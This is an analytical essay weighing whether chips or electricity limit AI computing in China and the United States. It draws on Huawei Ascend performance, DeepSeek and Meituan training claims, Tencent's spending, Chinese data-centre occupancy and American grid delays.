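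Liao is right about Huaweiopolis. About 6.5 million of its chips are old, repurposed or, like Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for running models, so it was bound to be bad at training them. A CloudMatrix has a full-speed network and more total memory bandwidth than Nvidia's rack, so ChinaTalk's objections are much weaker against it. They become stronger again at 8,192 chips, where the network is no longer uniform, and in training runs that need many such machines.

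But McGuire's point about the number of systems still applies, because bigger systems use up Huawei's chips faster. Liao shows that China can get useful work from the chips it has, which matters a great deal to a Chinese lab, but he doesn't show that good engineering can replace most of the chips it lacks. Liao himself says Huawei has yet to prove several things, including long-term stability, actual utilisation and the training of frontier models.

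### Running models suits weak chips better

A company serving users can run many copies of a model at once, each working independently. Generating text also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind, and each extra chip adds memory.

The design of recent models also helps make up for weaker chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and read. The chips then exchange many small messages, so the limited bandwidth of Huawei's links matters less.

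In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, across 320 dies with one expert on each. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second, or generated 1,943 output tokens per second with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. Relative to the chips' rated speeds, these rates were higher than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

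Employees of Huawei and a partner company wrote the paper, and they compared their results with other people's tests on older Nvidia chips. Their measure shows how much of its available speed the Ascend chip uses, so a slow chip can score well. When they cut the gap between tokens to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. A company that wants fast answers for each user therefore needs many more chips for the same total output.

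*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it takes about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to replace one of Nvidia's newer GB300s for running models. Training frontier models takes eight to ten, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication. Replacing 100,000 GB300s would therefore take about 300,000 Ascends for running models but 800,000 to a million for training. The training figure is more than half of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

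Cunningham also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much. These figures come from a model of the hardware, not measurements. If they are right, Huawei's newest chip doesn't need cheap electricity to make up for inefficiency when serving users, and its remaining disadvantage is that operators need three times as many chips as they would with GB300s.

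### Where electricity does replace chips

Electricity can substitute for some chips, most clearly by letting operators keep old ones running. An operator short of power removes old chips because new ones would do more with the same electricity, but an operator with power to spare can run both.

The gain from keeping chips longer depends on how fast supply is growing. A country that makes the same amount of compute every year has 67% more in use if it keeps its chips for five years instead of three. If output doubles every year, the two extra years add only 11%, because the old chips are such a small part of the total. Keeping chips longer would help China most if Huawei's output stalled when its foreign memory ran out.

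Operators can also run chips faster, but a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage. As a rule of thumb, power rises with the cube of speed, so running 10% faster takes about a third more power. The chip also gets hotter and may fail sooner. The gain would be smaller when a chip is generating text, because a faster processor doesn't speed up the memory. Running chips faster might add 10% to China's compute, far less than the fourfold or tenfold increase Huang had in mind.

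The third way is to use dies that a more demanding buyer would reject. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the Ascend 950, which differ in memory and number of working cores. Only some dies meet the target for speed and power, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lower grades. A customer with cheap electricity loses little by buying a chip that exceeds the power target.

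This could add a lot of processor dies. At the defect rate in the previous section, 35% of the Ascend 950's dies have no defects and another 37% have exactly one. If Huawei could switch off the faulty part and sell half of the one-defect dies, it would have about 50% more dies to sell, though the extra ones would be slightly slower. Shan and Patel report that Huawei grades its memory in the same way and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. This may help more, because processor dies are not Huawei's main shortage. Most of CXMT's HBM3E is still unusable, so any imperfect stacks that Huawei can accept are valuable.

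Together these methods might raise China's usable compute by tens of per cent, or perhaps by half if many rejected parts can be used. That gain would be useful but small compared with Nvidia's 25-fold lead in output.

### From a failed training run to live traffic

Chinese companies have made rapid progress with domestic chips, though the evidence for this varies widely in quality. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

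On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, a model it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or only the lighter work that follows. Huawei didn't specify which, and Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still saves its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

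Meituan, a food delivery company, has made the strongest claim about training. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's description of the model, *LongCat-2.0*, says that training used more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to restart from an earlier saved version. Anyone can download and test the model, but the account of the hardware is Meituan's own, and the company hasn't named the chipmaker.

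According to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*, Meituan said memory was its main bottleneck because each chip had much less than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800. The Ascend 910C and 950 have more than 80 gigabytes, so Cunningham suspects Meituan used the older 910B, which has 64, or something similar.

Cunningham finds the claim plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it took about 10²⁵ operations. He estimates that this required 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly a month on 50,000 chips. On those figures, each chip averaged about 68 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 at 40% utilisation would manage nearly 400 trillion, so fewer than 9,000 H100s could have done the job in the same time. Meituan's run is good evidence that a Chinese company can make a very large cluster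 of weak chips work, though on these estimates it took more than five times as many chips as it would have with H100s.

Larger runs may be possible too. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in about 49 days, although breakdowns and poor utilisation could extend that to 146 days. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The final run may also use only a fifth of the compute a lab needs to develop a model.

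According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia ones. Cunningham's estimates support that four-to-one ratio for running models but not for training them. The number of chips comes only from the leak. If it is right, and the chips are in CloudMatrix systems, they would draw about 23 megawatts, which is trivial for China's grid.

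The Sugon 8000, a 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou that started up in summer 2026, is harder to judge. Li reports that it could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens. China had reported processing 140 trillion tokens a day, so each card would process 70 to 140 million. Cunningham thinks an Ascend running the larger version of V4 could realistically process about 190 to 300 million a day. The Sugon cards may therefore be weaker than Ascends, though demand has probably grown since China published its figure, and different models need different amounts of computation. Li doesn't mention any large model that Sugon's customers have trained on the cluster.

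The evidence for serving users is firmer. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives results from two hours of operation. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the first token of an answer typically arrived after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens per second. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, but other developers can now run the code and check them.

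Much of that performance comes from reusing earlier work. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the system had already stored the results for 97.2% of the prompt tokens. A fully loaded card handled about 930,000 prompt tokens per second but calculated only 26,000 of them afresh. Caching is a legitimate way to save computation, and Nvidia's customers use it too, so the larger figure is a poor measure of the chip's speed.

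凤凰网 puts revenue per card at about 118 yuan (nearly $18) an hour at off-peak prices. If a card needs 2 kilowatts, its electricity costs 50 cents an hour even at Beijing's 25 cents per kWh. Free power would save less than 3% of that revenue, while a second card could double it. DeepSeek reportedly plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DTs (Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). A gigawatt would run 500,000 of them at 2 kilowatts each, well above the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

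### How good Huawei's software has become

Better software explains some of the progress since the failed run of 2025. Huawei fully open-sourced its programming platform, CANN, at the end of that year, and the Ascend 950 can run code written in the style programmers use for Nvidia chips. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Shan and Patel now call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

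Both could be right. DeepSeek has engineers who can rewrite the most basic parts of a program for a new chip, and it runs a few models at a large enough scale to make the effort worthwhile. A smaller company wants to run ordinary code without rewriting it. By August 2026 CANN had about 3,500 active developers a month, according to 陶. That is a small number for a platform meant to replace CUDA, but a few large labs do much of China's AI work, and their engineers may be enough to make most of the country's Ascend chips useful.

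Better software could also help China catch up despite having fewer chips. If Huawei's customers raised utilisation from 30% to 45%, they would get 50% more work from the same chips, about the same gain as the electricity-based methods could offer at best. Nvidia's software is more mature, so it may have less room to improve.

### Better algorithms and who gains from them

Chinese labs have also reduced the computation their models need. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for keeping track of the text. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the memory. The reductions would be smaller for a short question.

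American labs can use DeepSeek's published methods too, so a gain that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the ratio between the two countries unchanged. Epoch AI makes this point about any method that reduces the need for fast memory, because Nvidia is short of it too. Open publication may even favour the United States, because its leading labs can read DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own best methods secret.

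Even so, efficiency could help China more in two ways. First, some methods reduce the need for resources that China lacks. If models needed much less memory bandwidth, Huawei could do more with chips like the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. China could then use more of its processor dies, and its total compute would rise relative to America's. The effect would be smaller if Nvidia also switched to cheaper memory.

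The other applies if Huang is right that the abilities that worry Americans need only a certain amount of compute. Better algorithms would then let a country with fewer chips reach those abilities. The United States would reach them first, but China would reach them sooner than it otherwise would. DeepSeek placed V4 about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning, which is closer than China's shortage of chips might suggest. That supports Huang's view that China can build very capable models with the compute it has, though the result owes more to DeepSeek's engineering than to China's abundant power.

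## What China is short of in practice

China is short of good chips but not of electricity, judging by the signs of scarcity and surplus. Buyers wait for a scarce input, pay more for it and look for ways around the shortage, while some of a plentiful input goes unused. But some of the evidence has other explanations, and some of it counts against the view that China just needs more chips of any kind.

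### How much power the chips need

The electricity that Huawei's 1.5 million chips of 2026 will need depends on how much power each one uses at a real site. The earlier estimate of almost 2 kilowatts per chip divided the capacity of Horinger's running buildings by the number of chips, as if every rack were full. Epoch AI assumes that equipment fills only about 76% of the racks, which puts the Horinger chips' use at 170 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Its projections for another building, due to open in 2028, imply about 1.8 kilowatts for each Ascend 950DT.

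1.5 million Huawei chips, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, need 2.3 to 3 GW of IT power, about 0.2% of China's average generation in 2025. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to IT power, according to Epoch AI, but data centres typically use only 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Allowing for both, the chips would draw between 1.6 and 3.6 GW on average, at most 0.3% of China's generation. Chips from other Chinese companies might add a quarter to that.

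The optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, is a harder test. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. The 950DT needs more, about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, perhaps because its fast memory uses power but doesn't count toward the H100e rating. Huawei would have to roughly double its output every year to reach the 2030 figure. Chips from earlier years would still be running, so the total in use would be about twice 2030 production. The table uses these assumptions, and its last two rows also allow for overhead and idle time.

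| Huawei's chips in 2030 | At Horinger's efficiency | At the 950DT's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| IT power for that year's output | 25–38 GW | 43–65 GW |
| IT power for all chips in use | 50–76 GW | 86–130 GW |
| Average draw | 36–91 GW | 62–156 GW |
| Share of China's 2025 generation | 3–8% | 5–13% |

Electricity is unlikely to be the national limit even then. In the worst case, with every chip at full load and 50% overhead, the data centres would need 195 GW, about half of the 400 GW that Goldman Sachs expects China to have spare in 2030. The upper figures exceed China's official projection for all its computing centres, which works out at an average of 91 GW, so planners would have to revise it. But those figures are rather unrealistic, because each chip in the scenario provides about four H100e and, at the 950DT's efficiency, would draw more than 14 kilowatts including its share of the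 server's power. Huawei would have to make its chips far more efficient to keep them cool.

China would need well over 100 million H100 equivalents at Horinger's efficiency to use up Goldman's 400 GW. That is more than five times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

Some places can still run short of electricity even if China as a whole has enough. A gigawatt is less than 0.1% of China's generation, but it is more than the average demand of San Diego. Epoch AI mentions an unconfirmed plan to expand Horinger to as many as 50 buildings. At about 70 MW each, like the first four, they would need around 3.6 GW, which is more than all the chips Huawei is making in 2026 would need. A load of that size requires new lines and substations in one place, as well as power at night when the solar farms produce nothing. Operators who want to be close to users in Beijing or Shanghai can also pay five times as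 much for electricity as they would in western China. By 2030 electricity could therefore delay particular projects or determine where companies build them without limiting China's total compute.

The Chinese technology companies that complain about power object to its price, and they already have grid connections. According to Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy*, complaints about higher bills led Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia to offer the subsidies that Huang described.

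### What Huawei's largest campus shows

Cottier and Bye studied Horinger because it is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They first had to work out which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, and so need more cooling, so they left out the north zone. The estimate of 286 MW covers the four remaining buildings.

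Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One satellite image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. They found no such signs at one building, which they expect to start running by December.

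Satellites can't photograph the chips inside the buildings, so the researchers inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales. They assumed that each building uses the types Huawei was selling four months before the chips went into service. Nearly all the chips behind the estimate of 81,000 H100e are therefore Ascend 910Cs, with about 8,000 older 910Bs.

The table compares Horinger with Huawei's campus at Wuhu in eastern China and with three American sites. The figures for SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and the rest from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

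| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 0.27 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger because it has 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each watt. Horinger's lower power therefore accounts for more of the gap than its less efficient chips do.

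Huawei has no reason to build a gigawatt site without enough chips to fill it, even though China has plenty of electricity. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 946 MW site would need about 630,000 Ascends, more than 40% of Huawei's output for 2026, and would still have only 40% of Colossus 2's compute. Matching Colossus 2 with the type of chip used at Horinger would take about 1.5 million chips and 2.3 GW. China could supply that much power, but Huawei would have to put a whole year's chip production in one place.

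More power doesn't guarantee more compute in either the United States or China. New Carlisle, in Indiana, is the largest site by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but it has about a quarter less compute than Colossus 2. In China, Wuhu has more power than Horinger but about a third less compute.

Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips, so their study can't prove a shortage. Such inferences are uncertain. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. It had assumed that 910Cs filled the site, then switched to a mixture that included 83,600 Nvidia H20s, which are slow at arithmetic. On the same day, it lowered its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e.

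The 76% occupancy figure is also an average for the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, so Huawei's own occupancy could be higher or lower. If it is the same, about a quarter of Huawei's racks have space and cooling but no equipment. A chip shortage could explain the empty racks, but new data centres also tend to fill up gradually.

The construction dates may also point to a chip shortage. Two of the buildings were structurally complete or nearly complete in February 2025. One was running by June, but the other didn't start until about May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, for customers, or for the last cooling towers, which weren't in place in February 2025.

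### Queues, prices and rationing

Buyers' difficulty in getting chips is more direct evidence. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues in November 2026 that DeepSeek and others must wait more than a year for the latest chips. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs." The Information reports in *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he wanted to train more on domestic chips and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026.

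Long waits are common for new products, and Huawei was not due to start mass-producing the 950DT until the second half of 2026. The queue shows that buyers want more of Huawei's newest chips than it can make, but they might still be able to get older ones.

Huawei's decision about exports suggests a broader shortage. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply. Huawei gives up a lot by selling only in China, since foreign customers would help it establish its software as a rival to Nvidia's. But strong domestic demand is also a flattering reason to give for not selling abroad, and Huawei might have struggled to find foreign buyers anyway.

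The price rises that Chinese chipmakers made in September also suggest that chips are scarce. *小微日活3000万*, by 卫夕指北 (2026), a Chinese technology commentator who follows Tencent's earnings calls, reports that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had said in the previous quarter that it could resell computing capacity it had prepaid for a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that equipment prices would stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. Some of the high prices are due to the worldwide memory shortage, which makes AI hardware more expensive in every country.

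Chinese researchers were describing a shortage well before the American rule of November 2026. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said his team was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand," which left little compute for research. His ratio is larger than most estimates of the gap between the two countries, but he was comparing individual labs, and Chinese compute is spread across many companies.

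Another speaker, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, thought the gap might be widening because American companies keep many of their models private. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, but said China would need better chipmaking, wider adoption by businesses and more investment in basic research. He added that Chinese engineers were already expert at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked the appetite for risk to invent the next approach. *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (eWeek, 2026) does not report any of these speakers naming electricity as a problem.

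Lau said on Tencent's earnings call on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the company's next-generation model might take longer to release. Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months, most recently on 4 November. On 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Alibaba still had access to China's cheap electricity, so Wu's warning makes most sense if chips determine how many data centres are worth building.

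But Tencent also said it was mainly short of training compute. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said Chinese chips could already run efficient models such as Tencent's own Hy4 Flash, and produced far more tokens than the company had expected a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). 卫夕指北 quotes him as saying a surprisingly small number of the chips was enough.

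Tencent has an interest in reassuring shareholders that a US rule won't reduce its revenue. Still, Mitchell's remarks fit the evidence that weaker chips are much better at serving users than at training. They also suggest that the shortage has changed since January, when Lin said serving users took most of Alibaba's compute. As models need less compute to run, a company can serve the same customers with fewer chips, but it still needs large clusters of powerful chips to train the next model.

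Tencent seems to be rationing compute even for serving users. It has deliberately made Xiaowei, the AI assistant in WeChat, less capable than Meta's Muse. Lau said the plan was to offer all 1.4 billion WeChat users an adequate assistant and improve it as computing became more efficient, reaching Muse's level in 12 to 18 months. Xiaowei runs on a small model, and Tencent expects serving every WeChat user for a quarter to cost less than its chatbot Yuanbao did in a quarter earlier in the year. Tencent might have chosen a small model even with plenty of chips, since it also saves money. But the choice shows that compute is expensive enough to affect the design of its biggest product.

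Chips are still the scarce input, but some of the shortage comes from Beijing's own policy as well as from American controls. Reuters reported on 5 November that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. At roughly one H100e each, they would provide about two-thirds as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips and seems willing to accept less compute now to build up its own industry.

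### Why Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also get around the shortage by renting chips abroad. Kok and colleagues report an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's count implies about 37%. Even before the new rule, Chinese companies were scrambling for more capacity overseas.

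Chinese companies are unlikely to be going abroad for electricity. Data centres in western China can pay five cents per kWh, a price few places can beat. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk counts abroad would need less than 0.9 GW, or 0.07% of China's average generation. Chinese companies could easily power these chips at home if they were allowed to import them. In Malaysia, they can get a reliable supply of Nvidia's best chips, which they can't get in China.

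Some of this computing would be abroad even without a chip shortage. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has users all over the world and good reasons to keep servers near them. Foreign governments may also want their citizens' data to stay in their own countries. The 30% is therefore an upper limit on how much work the shortage has pushed abroad. Wang's figure is also only one analyst's estimate.

Reactions to the new rule suggest that chips are a large part of the attraction. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Tencent is pulling out of some computing contracts it has already paid for. Ho expects Chinese companies to compete for the computing power available at home. He thinks start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax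 will suffer most because they have to rent from their larger rivals.

### Data centres with nothing to do

China planned enough data centres for some to stand empty, as Huang says they do. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, counts more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. The projects it lists add up to more than 750 exaflops of planned capacity, seven times the national target of 105 for 2025. But we don't know how many of these centres were completed, have chips or have customers.

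*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, by Liang (2026) of the trade publication DIGITIMES, provides better evidence of idle computing power. She found in July 2026 that rising use of AI was causing shortages of advanced computing capacity while some of China's low- and mid-grade capacity remained underused. She attributes the underuse to incompatible software, poor matching of supply with demand, and inadequate systems for scheduling work.

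A hypothetical example shows how these problems combine. A provincial city buys 2,000 older chips from a small Chinese designer and opens a computing centre. A lab in Hangzhou needs chips, but its model won't run on these without months of rewriting code. Each chip also has too little memory, and 2,000 are too few for a large training run. Local companies could use them for small jobs but don't have enough work to keep them busy, so the chips sit idle. The lab is waiting for chips from Huawei, even though both it and the city have plenty of electricity.

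Data halls with power but no chips could use any new shipment immediately, but they would also confirm that chips are the scarce input. The underused chips in Liang's report are a bigger problem for Huang's argument. If many weak chips could always replace a few strong ones, Chinese labs would be competing for the country's idle chips instead of waiting a year for new ones. Huang could fairly reply that he meant large clusters of identical chips with fast links, such as Huawei's, rather than small batches scattered across dozens of cities. In that case, China needs large numbers of reasonably good chips with working software, which Huawei is struggling to supply.

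Chip counts may also overstate China's effective compute, because some of the chips they include may be idle. China could increase its effective compute by putting those chips to work, without making any more. If a third of the roughly 900,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count were idle because of poor software or scheduling, using them would add 300,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei produces in four months. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the idle share, and older chips may not be worth the effort.

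Software may be the hardest of Liang's three problems to solve. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they may accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when Western ones are hard to get. DeepSeek's engineers can adapt their models to Huawei's hardware, but they have little reason to do the same for every small brand of chip in a half-empty provincial data centre.

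### Money and customers

China's compute could also be limited by how much its companies can spend. Tom's Hardware cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that these companies would invest around $70 billion in data centres in 2026, while American companies were committing hundreds of billions. If the Chinese companies couldn't afford to invest more, the constraint would be money rather than chips.

But $70 billion is probably enough to buy everything Huawei can make. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT, so 1.5 million of them would cost $30 billion, leaving $40 billion for servers, buildings and foreign chips. The $70 billion forecast also looks too low now. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter rose 527% from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan, or about $12 billion. At that rate, Tencent alone would spend nearly $50 billion in a year.

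The spending has become a financial strain but not yet a limit. Tencent went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 13.7 billion three months later, largely because it was paying for computing power in advance. But it owns more than 500 billion yuan of shares in listed companies, so it could raise far more money if it had to. Start-ups have no such reserves, and a lack of money may already limit some of them more than a lack of chips.

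Demand is harder to judge. Tencent's AI work assistant, WorkBuddy, has more than ten million daily users and processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, compared with the 140 trillion China had earlier reported for the whole country. But Tencent was offering WorkBuddy free until 15 November, and people use more of a service when it is free. Some customers pay as much as 40,000 yuan ($6,000) a month for tokens, but Tencent's new AI products still lost 15.2 billion yuan in the quarter, mostly because of research and development.

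Tencent has also started to rent out more of its chips. 卫夕指北 thinks this is partly to show investors a return and partly because more efficient models have freed some capacity. Revenue from renting out chips grew by more than 30% in one quarter, so the freed capacity doesn't stay idle for long. If Chinese chip production grew several times over, companies might not be able to sell enough AI services to pay for all the chips. Money or demand would then limit China's compute long before electricity did.

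## Whether power shortages cancel the American lead in chips

Many American data centres are short of power, but electricity would decide the race in AI computing only if the shortage were large enough to offset Nvidia's lead of about 25 to 1 over Huawei in output.

### Chips with nowhere to go

The best-known evidence of a shortage comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In late 2025 he told the Bg2 podcast that he could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," and that this was already his problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He lacked "warm shells," empty buildings with power and water already connected. A shortage of finished buildings near a power supply is not quite the same as a shortage of electricity. He didn't say how many chips were idle.

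Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) also argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't reliably serve. A new data centre may therefore wait years for full service, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centres, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Transformers, which used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive, now take four or five years.

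The insurance broker Howden calculates that the power going to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). This growth was easier to absorb at first, because data centres started from almost nothing and still used only 1.9% of American electricity in 2018. By 2025 they took about 5% of grid capacity, which makes the same growth rate much harder to absorb. Howden estimates that data centres would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid to hold that share until 2030, and considers this unlikely.

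Delays are now common. In July, the research firm Currence found that developers had scheduled about 16 GW of large data centres to open in 2026 but were building only about 5 GW of that (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Currence expected 30 to 50% of the total to be late. Judging from its own figures, even more seems likely to be late, because the other 11 GW showed no sign of construction and these projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build.

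*The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) gives two examples. SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, has contracts for 8.8 GW of data centres, mostly for OpenAI, but is building only a fraction of that and has none in operation. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which has Oracle as its tenant, has had permit problems with a gas pipeline. Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which could protect it from the cost of delays, while assuring investors that the project was on track.

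Bryant also reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that American developers will have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they need to run the chips the bank expects to be sold. Its analysts wrote that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." Musk had predicted this for the third quarter of 2026, so his timing may have been roughly right.

But more power stations wouldn't end all of the delay, because developers also lack equipment, permits and workers. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese maker of power equipment, blames slow American construction partly on a shortage of technicians who can install high-voltage direct-current systems (Tu, 2026, *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*).

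### Paying more to skip the queue

A company that can't get a grid connection can generate its own electricity. Musk's Colossus complex, on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, uses on-site gas turbines as well as local utility power, according to Data Centre Magazine's *TOP 10*. His company installed 100,000 chips in a disused appliance factory there in 122 days. Fewer than 10% of the projects that Currence tracks would generate some or all of their own power, but they account for nearly half of the announced capacity.

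Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made the fullest case for these workarounds in March 2026 in *Dylan Patel*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, and Musk has complained that the wait for one type of turbine blade runs past 2030. Dylan Patel suggested that data centres "be inefficient" and use other equipment, such as converted aircraft engines, ship engines or fuel cells. He counted 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. He expects about half of new capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade, close to the share that Howden considers unlikely.

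He also sees a way to get more out of the existing grid. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest hours of summer, and much of it is idle the rest of the year. He estimates that data centres could use another 20% of the grid, or about 200 GW, if batteries and rarely used gas plants covered those few hours. He admits that the regulatory changes would be hard.

Companies will pay for expensive power because the chips cost so much more. According to Dylan Patel, owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and doubling the price of electricity would raise that to $1.50. AI labs have rented H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour. At that rate, an owner who leaves a chip idle for a year while waiting for a cheap grid connection loses about $21,000 in rent, while paying double for electricity over the same year would add less than $900.

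New generating equipment costs more, but still much less than the chips it powers. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Dylan Patel thinks data centres could afford $3,500. At Musk's figure of 3 kilowatts per chip, paying the higher price would add $6,000 per chip, when the chip itself costs roughly $40,000, and the generator should outlast the chip.

Money can't remove every obstacle, though. Generators that have been ordered still have to be delivered and installed, and on-site gas often needs a pipeline, as Project Jupiter does. Labour is another limit. The 1.2 GW site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. With the same number of workers per gigawatt, building 20 GW would take more than 80,000, many of them electricians and plumbers with years of training.

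### Power or silicon

Experts disagree about which input is scarcer in America. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that cloud companies had told him they began working on their power supply five or six years ago and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck, according to Stratechery. The companies had an incentive to say this because they wanted him to build more factories.

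In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) agreed with Wei's customers, writing in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that a shortage of data-centre power had held companies back in earlier years but that the supply of processors and memory was now the main limit. TSMC's 3 nm lines, which make Nvidia's newest chips, were on course to run at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

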